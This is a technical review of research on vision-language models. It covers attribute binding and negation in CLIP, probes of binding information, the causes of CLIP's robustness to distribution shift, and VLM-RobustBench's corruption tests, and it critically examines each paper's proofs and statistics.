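Every self-load coefficient (the diagonal of the table) is negative. Most of the others are positive, so adding details about the sofa's colour or location to a caption seems to make the sofa easier to recognise. Caption length alone can't explain this pattern, because extra words of any kind lengthen the caption.

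There are exceptions. Adding relations made attributes harder to recognise in six of the seven models, although the effect was statistically significant only for Qwen3. In captions with only objects and attributes, adding attributes made objects significantly harder to recognise in four models. NegCLIP has the largest self-load for relations, at −7.13, so training on swapped captions didn't prevent this effect.

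The design may produce some of the self-load. If a caption names one object, all four false captions replace that object, and a model that clearly recognises the sofa will probably reject a chair, a bed, a table and a bench. If the caption names four objects, the program tends to spread the changes across them, and the model has to recognise all four. The score would fall even if each object were as easy to recognise as before. Replacing the same element in all four false captions, however many elements the caption contains, would remove this effect.

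Gandhi and colleagues suggest that models may have limited room to represent several elements of the same kind. They leave open whether the problem lies in encoding the elements or in matching captions to images.

### Is one vector per image enough?

Kang and colleagues blame the matching method. They set out four conditions for an ideal version of CLIP:

1. **Content.** An image scores higher with the names of objects it contains than with the names of others, and images of the same object in different colours or places are more alike than images of different objects.
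2. **Binding.** A red car beside a black ball gets a different vector from a black car beside a red ball, and an image of a red object is closer to the word "red" than an image of the same object in another colour.
3. **Spatial relations.** Images with the same objects in different arrangements get different vectors, and images that share an arrangement are more alike than images that don't.
4. **Negation.** "Not a chair" is further from "a chair" than from any other text, and it fits an image of a chair worse than any other text does. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are more alike than "a chair" and "a penguin", because many images fit both negated captions.

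The abstract claims that no space of this kind can meet any two of these conditions, but the proofs cover only the three pairs that include content.

Write i(·) for the vector of an image and t(·) for that of a text. The proof about binding starts from the lemma, mentioned in the first section, that a two-object image's vector is the sum of its objects' vectors. It then assumes that giving an object x the attribute a moves its vector slightly towards the word for a:

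$$i(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,i(x)+p\,t(a)$$

with δ small and p the same for both objects. For objects x and y with attributes a and b, the combined vector is therefore proportional to

$$(1-\delta)\big(i(x)+i(y)\big)+p\,t(a)+q\,t(b)$$

where q plays the same role for b as p does for a. Exchanging the attributes leaves this sum unchanged, so the red car and black ball get the same vector as the black car and red ball.

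The content condition doesn't strictly require the lemma, but a critic can still reject the second step, because "red" could move a car's vector in a different direction from a ball's. Kang and colleagues added random noise and found that the two scenes still had a similarity of about 1, but their condition only requires a similarity below 1.

The proof about negation has a similar weakness. It places "not a chair" as far as possible from images of chairs, which makes its vector the exact opposite of theirs. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are then exactly as similar as "a chair" and "a penguin", which violates the last part of condition 4.

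The conditions on content and negation can hold together even if a negated caption isn't the exact opposite of its object's vector. Suppose each negated caption is 0.6 times the opposite of its object's vector plus 0.8 times a direction that all negated captions share and that is perpendicular to every object's vector. If two objects have similarity s, their negated captions have similarity 0.36s + 0.64, which is greater than s whenever s is below 1. An image of a chair scores −0.6 with "not a chair", its lowest score with any caption as long as no two objects have a similarity of −0.6 or less. The vectors for images and plain captions are unchanged, so content is unaffected.

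The spatial proof uses three images. The first shares a location with the second and a relation with the third. In the proof, the second and third have opposite spatial components, so the first can't be similar to both. Using separate directions for location and relation avoids the conflict.

These objections show that a suitable space can exist, but training may still fail to find it. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, attribute the problem to the training objective. They argue that a text encoder can satisfy CLIP's objective perfectly and still fail to distinguish a caption from a version with words swapped, replaced or added. This can be true only if the training data don't pair the two captions with different images, because one caption vector can't match two different image vectors perfectly.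 If they are right, better training examples might solve a problem that Kang and colleagues attribute to geometry.

### Negation and a more detailed comparison

NegBench, which Alhamoud and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether models understand captions that describe what is absent from an image. For example, a CLIP-based image search engine may return yellow coats for the query "not a yellow coat". Kang and colleagues tested several dual encoders on two parts of NegBench, as well as on What's Up and CLEVR-bind, which tests attribute binding. Chance is 25% in every column.

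| | NegBench, COCO | NegBench, VOC | What's Up | CLEVR-bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 41.5 | 37.9 | 30.5 | 20.2 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 39.2 | 38.3 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| NegCLIP | 31.4 | 26.5 | 33.2 | 21.8 |
| SigLIP | 26.3 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 13.3 |
| BLIP | 20.5 | 20.7 | 24.4 | 11.1 |
| Similarity map, trained on COCO | 48.6 | 49.0 | 63.7 | 39.9 |

CLIP does better than chance on negation but still gets most items wrong. NegCLIP does worse than both CLIP models, so its training on swapped captions didn't help here.

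The last row is Kang and colleagues' own remedy. It compares every word of the caption with every patch of the image, instead of comparing one vector for the whole caption with one for the whole image. To do this, it uses the word and patch vectors that CLIP computes but normally discards. A small neural network then scores the resulting map of similarities. For words such as "left of" or "no", the method replaces the similarities with a fixed pattern, which the network learns to recognise.

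When the network learned from artificial images instead of COCO, it reached 62.6% on What's Up. Fine-tuning CLIP on the same images gave 25.5%, and training a network to score pairs of single vectors gave 25.4%, so training on those images alone doesn't explain the gain. Access to the patches isn't sufficient either, since a small transformer that received the full maps reached only 29.4%. Without the fixed patterns, the original network fell to 48.6%.

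### Where the binding information is

Most current image encoders produce a vector, called a spatial token, for each patch of the image, and many also produce a summary token for the whole image. CLIP-style training uses a single summary, while generative VLMs usually receive all the spatial tokens. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information about binding each representation contains.

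They drew images with 18 objects, each a combination of one of eight colours and one of eight shapes. There are 64 possible objects, so a list O of 64 yes-or-no entries describes which ones are present. If Z is the encoder's representation, the binding information is the reduction in uncertainty about O:

$$I(O;Z)=H(O)-H(O\mid Z)$$

H(O), the uncertainty about the list without the representation, is 39.9 bits, which corresponds to about a trillion equally likely lists. Huang and colleagues estimated the remaining uncertainty by training classifiers, called probes, to predict the list from the representation.

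The best probe of the summary token recovered 19.4 bits, or 48.5%. A probe that could select among the spatial tokens recovered 36.8 bits, or 92.2%. These are lower limits, since a better probe might find more.

The summary token contains a good deal of information about which colour goes with which shape, but hardly any of it is in a form that a linear comparison can use. This matters because comparing an image vector with a fixed caption by cosine similarity is a linear operation. A linear probe recovered only 14.3% of the information from the summary token, and this fell to 0.8% when Huang and colleagues subtracted what the probes could learn from the colours and shapes alone. After the same subtraction, the figure for the best probe was 42.4%.

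This is indirect evidence about CLIP, because the experiment used DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Linear classifiers that Koishigarina and her co-authors trained on CLIP's image vectors did much better, but on images with only two objects. Huang and colleagues probed two versions of CLIP, using the summary token together with the average of the spatial tokens. After the same subtraction, they recovered 47.7% and 56.4% on a similar set of coloured shapes, with the higher figure for the version that takes larger images. Probes also show only what a representation contains, not whether the model uses it.

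### How a generative VLM finds an object

Having the spatial tokens doesn't guarantee correct binding, because the language model still has to pick out the right ones. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) studied how Qwen2-VL-7B does this. They showed it a grid of coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one, and asked it to describe the remaining shape.

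The model's middle layers first represented the position of the missing object, and later layers used that position to retrieve the object's colour and shape. The position served as an index that identified the object regardless of its appearance.

Assouel and colleagues tested whether the model relies on such indices by asking it for the colour of a shape and swapping the position information of two objects in the later layers. The model then tended to name the other object's colour, and the swap was 93% to 99% effective. It was far less effective in earlier layers.

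The indices were weaker when objects shared colours and shapes, which is also when binding errors are most common. Assouel and colleagues then replaced the weak position information with an average from images in which the objects were more distinct. These are the results in percent:

| Grid | Distinct objects | Objects that share features | Same, with replaced position information |
|---|---|---|---|
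| 3 × 3 | 99 | 89 | 94 |
| 4 × 4 | 79 | 59 | 70 |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so weak indices are a cause of the errors, at least in this model, but not the only one. It is unclear why shared features weaken the indices.

### Pointing at objects one by one

People can avoid binding errors by attending to one object at a time. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a similar procedure helps VLMs. They fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly and another to list each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering.

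In the search task, the model had to say whether an image contained a particular object, such as a blue H among blue Fs and green Hs. Each training image had 50 objects and at most one target. Both versions were nearly perfect on new images with one target, even when the target's combination of colour and shape had never been a target in training. With more targets, which should make the task easier, only the pointing version remained accurate. The direct version had apparently learned a statistical pattern that depended on there being a single target.

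In the counting task, the models trained on images with up to 10 objects and had to count 11 to 15 in the test. The direct version fell to 0%, while the pointing version still did well. This result is weaker evidence about binding, because counting every object doesn't require knowing which colour belongs to which shape. The pointing version also numbers the objects as it lists them, so it can take the total from the last number.

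Other experiments suggest that pointing changes how a model processes the image. In Molmo-7B, a VLM already trained to point, attention moved from object to object and closely matched the coordinates in the text. When Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the attention pattern for one object with that for a later one, the model continued from the later object and skipped those in between. In Qwen2.5-VL, learning to point greatly reduced attention to distractors, which are objects that share a colour or shape with the target.

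Pointing isn't yet a general remedy. On real photographs, the pointing version generalized better to larger counts, but both versions did poorly even on the counts they were trained on. The training also requires a correct list of coordinates for every example. A program can generate these lists for artificial scenes, but Haputhanthri and colleagues think this is unlikely to be feasible for a wide range of tasks. They suggest looking for ways to build serial attention into more general training, such as the reinforcement learning that teaches language models to reason without worked examples.

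## CLIP under distribution shift: unfamiliar domains and unseen combinations

Under distribution shift, a model has to recognise familiar things in unfamiliar kinds of picture. For example, it should give a pencil sketch of a banana the same label as a photograph of one. In 2021, CLIP seemed far better at this than earlier image classifiers, and researchers spent the next few years arguing about why.

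To use CLIP as a classifier, a tester writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a banana", and takes the caption most similar to the image as CLIP's answer. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the categories. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with ResNet-101, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. These are the results in percent for ImageNet and five test sets based on its categories:

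| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | mostly ordinary photographs | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | new images, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-R | art, patterns and other renditions | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| ObjectNet | objects with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet Sketch | black and white sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 |
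| ImageNet-A | photographs that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong | 2.7 | 77.1 |

The largest difference, on ImageNet-A, is the least informative. ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, and ResNet-101 is so closely related to ResNet-50 that it is almost guaranteed a low score. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so CLIP's 88.9% there doesn't show that it classifies art more accurately than photographs. But the difference on sketches is also large, and neither objection applies to it.

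### Effective robustness

ResNet-101 and CLIP are easy to compare because they have the same accuracy on ImageNet. Most pairs of models don't, and classifiers that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the shifted test sets as well. Effective robustness corrects for this. It is the accuracy on shifted data above what accuracy on ordinary data predicts. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, define it for a model f as

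$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

where β is a curve fitted to the results of many ImageNet classifiers. The curve is close to a straight line if each accuracy a is first converted to log(a/(1 − a)).

For CLIP on sketches, the shifted accuracy is 60.2% and the ordinary accuracy is 76.2%. ResNet-101 can stand in for the curve at that point, so β(76.2) is about 25.2, and

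$$\rho\approx 60.2-25.2=35.0$$

ResNet-101's accuracy drops 51 points from photographs to sketches, while CLIP's drops 16, so CLIP closes 69% of the gap on this test set. Radford and colleagues' main figure, an average over seven shifted sets, is up to 75%.

A model's effective robustness can fall even when its accuracy on shifted images drops only slightly. Radford and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image vectors, using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while accuracy on sketches fell by 2.8 points to 57.4%. Since β is much higher at 85.4 than at 76.2, nearly all of CLIP's average effective robustness disappeared.

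OpenAI's announcement of CLIP explains the result by comparing ImageNet classifiers to a student who has studied only past exam questions. On this view, CLIP's ImageNet score is a better guide to its general ability because CLIP didn't train for that test. Radford and colleagues were more cautious and noted that the size and variety of CLIP's training data, or its use of language, could also be responsible. The announcement contains some evidence that what the training data covers matters. CLIP correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, compared with 99.75% for people, and OpenAI gives this as an example of poor generalisation to images that the training data didn't cover.

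### Captions or training images?

The main experiments on the cause date from 2022 to 2024. They used early kinds of CLIP model, so their scores are out of date, but the same question applies to any model trained on web images.

Fang and colleagues tested five explanations: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the captions used in training, the captions used at test time, and the contrastive loss. Earlier studies had ruled out size, because training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

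To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues built ImageNet-Captions, which pairs 463,622 ImageNet photographs with their original titles, descriptions and tags from Flickr. They trained two models on these photographs, one with the captions and CLIP's method, the other with the category labels. The two had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption model with OpenAI's trained text encoder improved its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

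They then did the reverse, keeping a varied set of images but removing most of the language. They trained a network on about 15 million Flickr images without text, then trained it further on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet category. The network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions did only slightly better, with 37.9% and 19.9%.

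The other two explanations did no better. Contrastive training on ImageNet's images alone gave little or no effective robustness. Changing the captions at test time sometimes raised it, but only as much as mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses would. Random guesses are equally inaccurate on both kinds of image, so mixing them in narrows the gap by lowering accuracy on photographs.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the training images explain CLIP's robustness almost entirely. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers collect varied images without labelling them by hand. The Flickr experiment is good evidence that a model can be robust without learning from full captions. It is harder to conclude that captions add nothing, because the best model trained on the original ImageNet-Captions texts reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches, so low that a modest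 benefit would be hard to detect. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) takes the opposite view to Fang and colleagues.

### Removing images that resemble the test

If the training images are responsible, CLIP may have seen the test images or very similar ones. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for such images in LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images that other researchers had used to reproduce CLIP. They found that it contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet Sketch, while ImageNet's own training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION also did better on sketches that resembled its training images, correctly classifying 35% of those with no close counterpart and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

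To find out how much of CLIP's robustness depends on these images, the researchers filtered LAION to be no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is. They started with about 200 million LAION images, after removing duplicates. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images. They added ImageNet's training images to every version of the dataset. The scores are percentages.

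| Removed from the training data | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 |
| Images too close to ImageNet Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 |
| Images too close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 |
| Images too close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 |

An ImageNet classifier with 68.34% accuracy on ordinary photographs should get roughly 14% on sketches. The model in the second row has an effective robustness of about 31 points, and the model in the first row about 36. Test-like images account for only five of those 36 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that these images contribute to the robustness but aren't its main cause. They measured similarity with a CLIP model's own image vectors, so the removal would have missed any test-like images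 whose resemblance those vectors don't capture.

### Removing whole styles

A more important gap was that CLIP could still learn what sketches look like. The removal deleted a sketch of a dog if it was too close to one in the test, but it kept many sketches of other things.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the style itself from the training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Images that preserve fine texture count as natural, while those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches and paintings, count as renditions. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the whole collection, setting the thresholds so that 98% of the images placed in a category belonged there.

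By this strict standard, at least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images, or about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The training set in the last row of the table above still contained at least 6.4% renditions, or about 12 million images. ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R therefore never tested CLIP on an unfamiliar style.

The sorting produced LAION-Natural, a set of 57 million natural images. CLIP models trained on it did noticeably worse on renditions, falling to about the level of ImageNet classifiers, according to Mayilvahanan and colleagues. The smaller number of images is unlikely to explain this, because randomly removing training images leaves effective robustness unchanged. The experiment may even overestimate how well CLIP handles renditions without training on them, since up to 2% of LAION-Natural, or about a million images, may not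 be natural, and some of those could be renditions.

Several of the shifted test sets, including ImageNet-R, were also impure, with at least 5% of their images in the opposite style. A model can get these images right without being able to handle the style the set is supposed to test, so the researchers cleaned the test sets before using them.

### New tests for models trained on the web

The older test sets were designed around ImageNet classifiers, so they may miss the weaknesses of models trained on other data. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), Wang, Lin and colleagues introduced CounterAnimal to find CLIP's own weaknesses. They grouped photographs of each animal by background, then paired a background on which a CLIP model does well with one on which it does much worse, such as snow and grass for polar bears.

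Other CLIP models, with different designs and training data, also lost accuracy on the less common backgrounds, while ImageNet classifiers lost less. This shows that CLIP still relies on the background despite its success on sketches. But the comparison with ImageNet classifiers is biased against CLIP, because the designers chose the backgrounds using a CLIP model's errors. ImageNet-A is similarly biased against ImageNet classifiers, because its photographs were chosen using the errors of one of them, ResNet-50.

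LAION-C, from Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), addresses the same problem for corruptions. The standard corruption test for image classifiers uses effects such as blur and compression, which are common in web images, so a model trained on web images may do well because it has seen these effects before. LAION-C uses six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur in web data, including mosaics and overlaid geometric shapes. These were difficult even for generative VLMs such as GPT-4o. But the best models matched or beat the best human observers in a laboratory comparison, so a low score on LAION-C doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less robust than people.

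### Training on controlled mixtures

Removing test-like sketches from the training data reduced CLIP's performance only slightly, while removing all renditions eliminated most of its advantage. Both results make sense if CLIP can combine what it learns from different images. For example, a model that has seen photographs of dogs and sketches of cats might be able to recognise a sketch of a dog.

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this directly by controlling which styles and object categories appeared in the training data. Their main base dataset was ImageNet-Captions with additional photographs. They added images from DomainNet, which shows each category in clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles, and kept the total amount of training data about the same.

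The sketch test used the same held-out categories for every model. Every model's training data included photographs of these categories, but only the model in the last row was also trained on sketches of them. The possible answers were all of DomainNet's categories. The scores are percentages.

| Training data | Accuracy on sketches of held-out categories |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 |
| Photographs, and sketches of other DomainNet categories | 19.2 |
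| Photographs, and sketches of categories outside DomainNet | 27.1 |
| Photographs and the other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, and sketches of other DomainNet categories | 28.1 |
| The same, and sketches of categories outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| The same, and sketches of all DomainNet categories | 44.3 |

Training on a variety of styles helped. A model trained on clip art, paintings and every other style except sketches scored 30.1%, almost 11 points more than the model trained only on photographs. When Kempf and colleagues added styles one at a time, some raised accuracy considerably, while others had little effect or slightly lowered it.

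Surprisingly, training on sketches of some DomainNet categories made the model slightly worse at sketches of the other categories, whether or not the training data also included other styles. An unseen combination of a known style and a known category was therefore harder than a new style.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a shortcut. If the training data contain sketches of cats and horses but never of dogs, the model can learn that a sketch always shows a cat or a horse, which is no longer true in the test. A model that has never seen a sketch has no reason to learn this. To test this explanation, they replaced the DomainNet sketches with sketches of categories that weren't among the possible answers. Accuracy rose by about eight or nine points (third and sixth rows of the table).

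This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the models stopped learning the shortcut. A model could still have learned that sketches show only the categories it has seen in that style. The test could no longer reveal this mistake because none of those categories was available as an answer. The mistake could still affect a user who asks the model to choose among categories it has seen as sketches and categories it hasn't. The replacement sketches also came from a different collection, ImageNet Sketch, which may have helped for other reasons.

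Even the best model trained without sketches of the held-out categories scored 7.4 points below the one trained on them. Kempf and colleagues therefore describe CLIP's ability to generalise as weak. They obtained consistent results with other image encoders, SigLIP's loss and larger base datasets. However, their training sets held only about 0.5 to 10 million samples, compared with 400 million for the original CLIP.

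The experiment suggests why removing test-like images from LAION had so little effect in 2023. Millions of renditions of many different things remained, so CLIP could probably combine a familiar style with a familiar object. Kempf and colleagues propose this explanation but note that other factors could have contributed.

Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on similar mixtures. The classifiers became more robust as the variety of styles increased, which supports Fang and colleagues' emphasis on training images. But CLIP consistently did better, which Kempf and colleagues think may be due to its richer captions. Captions may therefore be more useful than the 2022 experiments suggested.

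### When combination fails completely

Quick doodles were an exception to the benefit of training on varied styles. With all the other styles in the training data, CLIP scored 50.7% on doodles of categories it had seen as doodles, but 1.7% on doodles of categories it had seen only in other styles. It had learned to recognise doodles of particular categories, but not how doodles relate to pictures in other styles.

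Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions, half of which named the image's style. This might have led the model to represent doodles as a separate group, and the image vectors for doodles did lie apart from the others. When the researchers removed the style from every caption, the vectors moved closer together, but accuracy on the unseen categories fell to 0.7%.

The difference seems to arise earlier in the network. For each category and style, the researchers identified the neurons that contributed most to the model's answer and the strongest connections between them. On a measure of how similar these groups of neurons were across styles, doodles scored 0.218 and the other styles 0.268. If the model processes doodles of cats separately from other pictures of cats, its knowledge of dogs in other styles won't help it recognise a doodle of a dog. The evidence is correlational, and the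 researchers didn't show that increasing the overlap between these groups would fix the failure.

### Objects never seen together

A second kind of new combination involves two or more objects in the same picture. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) studied these with retrieval, using captions to find images and images to find captions. The study used two standard photo collections and CLIP models trained on five datasets, ranging from 3 million to 400 million images.

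Using a list of 945 nouns from earlier work, the researchers counted how often each object occurred in each training set. An object counted as present only if the caption mentioned it and an image tagger found it in the picture. A test item counted as a new combination if the model had seen each of its objects in training, but never all of them together. New combinations made up 17% to 44% of the items when the model searched for images, and 89% to 98% when it searched for captions. The share is high for caption searches because many photographs contain background objects, which make the full list of objects unusual.

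When the models searched for images, they did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. They did slightly worse when they searched for captions. In both cases, success depended on how often the individual objects had occurred in training. For an item x with n objects, Wiedemer and colleagues used the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies:

$$f_{\text{avg}}(x)=\Big(\prod_{o\in x}f(o)\Big)^{1/n}$$

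A search for two objects succeeds only if the model recognises both, so the two success rates are multiplied. If the model finds the right image 90% of the time from one object and 80% from the other, and these successes are independent, it will succeed on both 72% of the time.

Rare objects have a large influence on the geometric mean. If a training set contains one object a million times and another 100 times, the geometric mean of the counts is 10,000, the same as if each object occurred 10,000 times. Adding 9,900 images of the rare object raises the mean tenfold, to 100,000, while adding 9,900 images of the common one hardly changes it. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore advise developers to balance the objects in their training data. However, they didn't train models on balanced data, so their evidence for this advice is a correlation. Rare objects may also be harder to recognise for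 other reasons, such as their size in the picture.

Some of the combinations may be less new than they seem. If a photograph shows a dog beside a bicycle but the caption mentions only the dog, the count omits the bicycle, even though the image encoder had access to it. An item with three objects also counts as new if each pair has appeared together but all three have not. The researchers list such partial combinations as an open question.

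### Why this is compatible with binding failures

CLIP can succeed with new combinations yet fail tests such as CompoSET, where the models couldn't match two objects to their colours, because the tasks require different abilities. To find a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle, a model has to recognise that both are present. If few other photographs in the collection contain both, it can find the right one without recognising how they are related.

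Even the word-sum encoder from the first section could do the same. Its vector for "dog and bicycle" will match an image vector that records both objects, whether or not the two ever occurred together in training. But it can't distinguish a black dog and a red bicycle from a red dog and a black bicycle, however often dogs, bicycles and both colours appeared in training.

Kempf and colleagues' experiment doesn't test binding either. In each test image, the model has to recognise one object category in one style, so there is no second object to cause confusion. Wiedemer and colleagues expect that their results may extend to an attribute of a single object, since recognising the object and recognising the attribute are roughly independent. They warn that performance may be less predictable when several objects each have their own attributes.

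## VLM-RobustBench: damaged images, distracting content and reworded questions

In a corruption test, the tester asks a model a question about a picture, damages the picture by a set amount and asks again. This changes the picture less than replacing a photograph of a dog with a sketch of one. Hendrycks and Dietterich established the pattern for corruption testing in 2019 with ImageNet-C, the standard test of graded corruptions for image classifiers. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) adapts the idea for generative VLMs.

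VLM-RobustBench has 49 image transformations. Forty-two of them, including blur, noise, fog, compression and rotation, come in three strengths. The other seven, such as flipping the image or inverting its colours, are either on or off. That makes 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 settings, and the question stays the same in all of them.

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) with 4 to 30 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial systems. The main comparison covers the nine models that answer without writing out their reasoning first. The questions come from two multiple-choice tests. MMBench questions mostly depend on what is visible in the image, while MMMU-Pro has university-style questions with ten options each, across 30 subjects. To keep the evaluation manageable, the researchers used a fifth of each test.

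### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on corrupted ones. A model that hardly uses the image has little to lose, however, so Saxena and colleagues also remove the image altogether. Visual gain (VG) is accuracy with the clean image minus accuracy without it, and relative corruption error (RCE) is the drop as a share of that gain:

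$$\mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{no image}}}\times 100\%$$

At 100%, the corrupted image is worth no more to the model than no image. These are the figures for Qwen3-VL-4B and the corruption that hurt it most on each test, in percent:

| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean image | 88.4 | 31.5 |
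| Accuracy, no image | 40.2 | 24.4 |
| Accuracy, worst corruption | 62.1 | 24.1 |
| Accuracy drop | 26.3 | 7.4 |
| Visual gain | 48.2 | 7.1 |
| Relative corruption error | 55 | 104 |

By this measure, the smaller drop is more serious, because on MMMU-Pro the model did slightly worse with the corrupted image than with no image. Saxena and colleagues call such corruptions truly adversarial. The difference is probably a single question, though. The published MMMU-Pro drops are multiples of about 0.31 points, which fits a test of 324 questions rather than the 532 that the paper reports. If the test had 324 questions, the model got 24 fewer right with the corrupted image than with the original, and 23 fewer with no image.

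Relative corruption error is unstable when visual gain is small, because visual gain is the denominator and small errors in it have a large effect. A three-point change in Qwen3-VL-4B's score without the image is well within the sampling error for 324 questions. If that score had been three points higher, the model's relative corruption error would have been 58% on MMBench and 180% on MMMU-Pro. If it had been three points lower, the figures would have been 51% and 73%.

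The same model's average over all 133 settings on MMMU-Pro is −6.8%, so the typical corruption raised its accuracy by about half a point. Saxena and colleagues take this to confirm that the model makes little use of the images. The low visual gain already suggests this, and the negative average adds little evidence because all 133 settings are compared with the same clean run. If the model got two of the clean questions wrong by chance, most corruptions will seem to help.

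ImageNet-C also introduced a way to rank models, the mean corruption error. For each corruption, a model's error rates at all severities are summed and divided by the same sum for a reference model. These ratios are then averaged over the corruptions. On MMBench, with Gemma-3-12B as the reference, Qwen3-VL-30B has the lowest, and so best, score at 62.9%. But this score mostly reflects its accuracy on clean images, where it gets 9.3% of the questions wrong and Gemma 14.7%, a ratio of 63.3%. The largest exception is InternVL3.5-8B, whose ratio rises from 74.1% on clean images to 81.2% on corrupted ones.

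### Which changes hurt most

On MMBench, all nine models lost most from the strongest upsampling, which enlarges the image by a factor of six. It cost them between 26.3 and 33.9 points. The next table gives the average drop for two of the four model families, in percentage points, at low, middle and high strength:

| | Qwen3-VL: low | middle | high | InternVL3.5: low | middle | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
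| Upsampling | 2.31 | 13.05 | 28.65 | 3.83 | 17.55 | 30.56 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.78 | 6.02 | 25.32 | 0.78 | 7.94 | 26.30 |
| Shot noise | 0.55 | 2.19 | 5.12 | 3.28 | 5.98 | 12.39 |
| Glass blur | 6.96 | 5.59 | 4.10 | 9.81 | 8.28 | 7.11 |
| JPEG compression | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

Heavy JPEG compression lowers scores by less than a point, while mild glass blur, which displaces neighbouring pixels as frosted glass does, lowers them by 7 to 10 points. Saxena and colleagues report an average drop of 8.1 points across all nine models for mild glass blur, compared with 1.6 for darkening an image to a tenth of its brightness. The 1.6 is probably too low. Their appendix gives a drop of 3.99 for the three Qwen models, which is still smaller than the drop from glass blur, and the other six models would have to average 0.4 to bring the overall mean down to 1.6.

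VLM-RobustBench concludes that how severe a corruption looks is a poor guide to how difficult it is for a model, and that VLMs are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". The paper suggests that this is because image encoders cut a picture into patches and depend on the fine structure inside each patch. Darkening preserves that structure, while glass blur and elastic distortion rearrange it.

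The label "mild" may not be accurate, though. The researchers chose the strengths themselves and report no test of how much each one bothers people. Glass blur also becomes less harmful as its strength increases. Only the width of the blur changes in their list of parameters, so the pixels may be equally displaced at all three strengths. If so, the extra blur could be smoothing over the displacement, which would make the lowest setting the harshest.

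A stronger version of a corruption did less damage than a weaker one in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. Some reversals on MMMU-Pro are bound to happen by chance, because many corruptions hardly matter there and one question is worth 0.31 points. Saxena and colleagues argue that the reversals can't be sampling noise because fixed random seeds make every run repeatable, but the results still depend on which questions are in the test.

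The upsampling result is puzzling, since enlarging a picture shouldn't remove anything from it. Shrinking does remove detail, yet reducing images to a scale of 0.15 lowered the Qwen models' scores by only 4.9 points. Saxena and colleagues blame artefacts of interpolation, the method of estimating new pixels from their neighbours. However, they give only the enlargement factor and don't say what the program does next. If it crops the enlarged picture back to its old dimensions, the model receives one thirty-sixth of the scene, without the evidence needed for many answers.

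### Does a flip preserve the right answer?

Turning the image upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions caused at full strength. Mirroring it from left to right lowered scores by 6.9 points. Saxena and colleagues infer that VLMs have strong priors about which way up things are.

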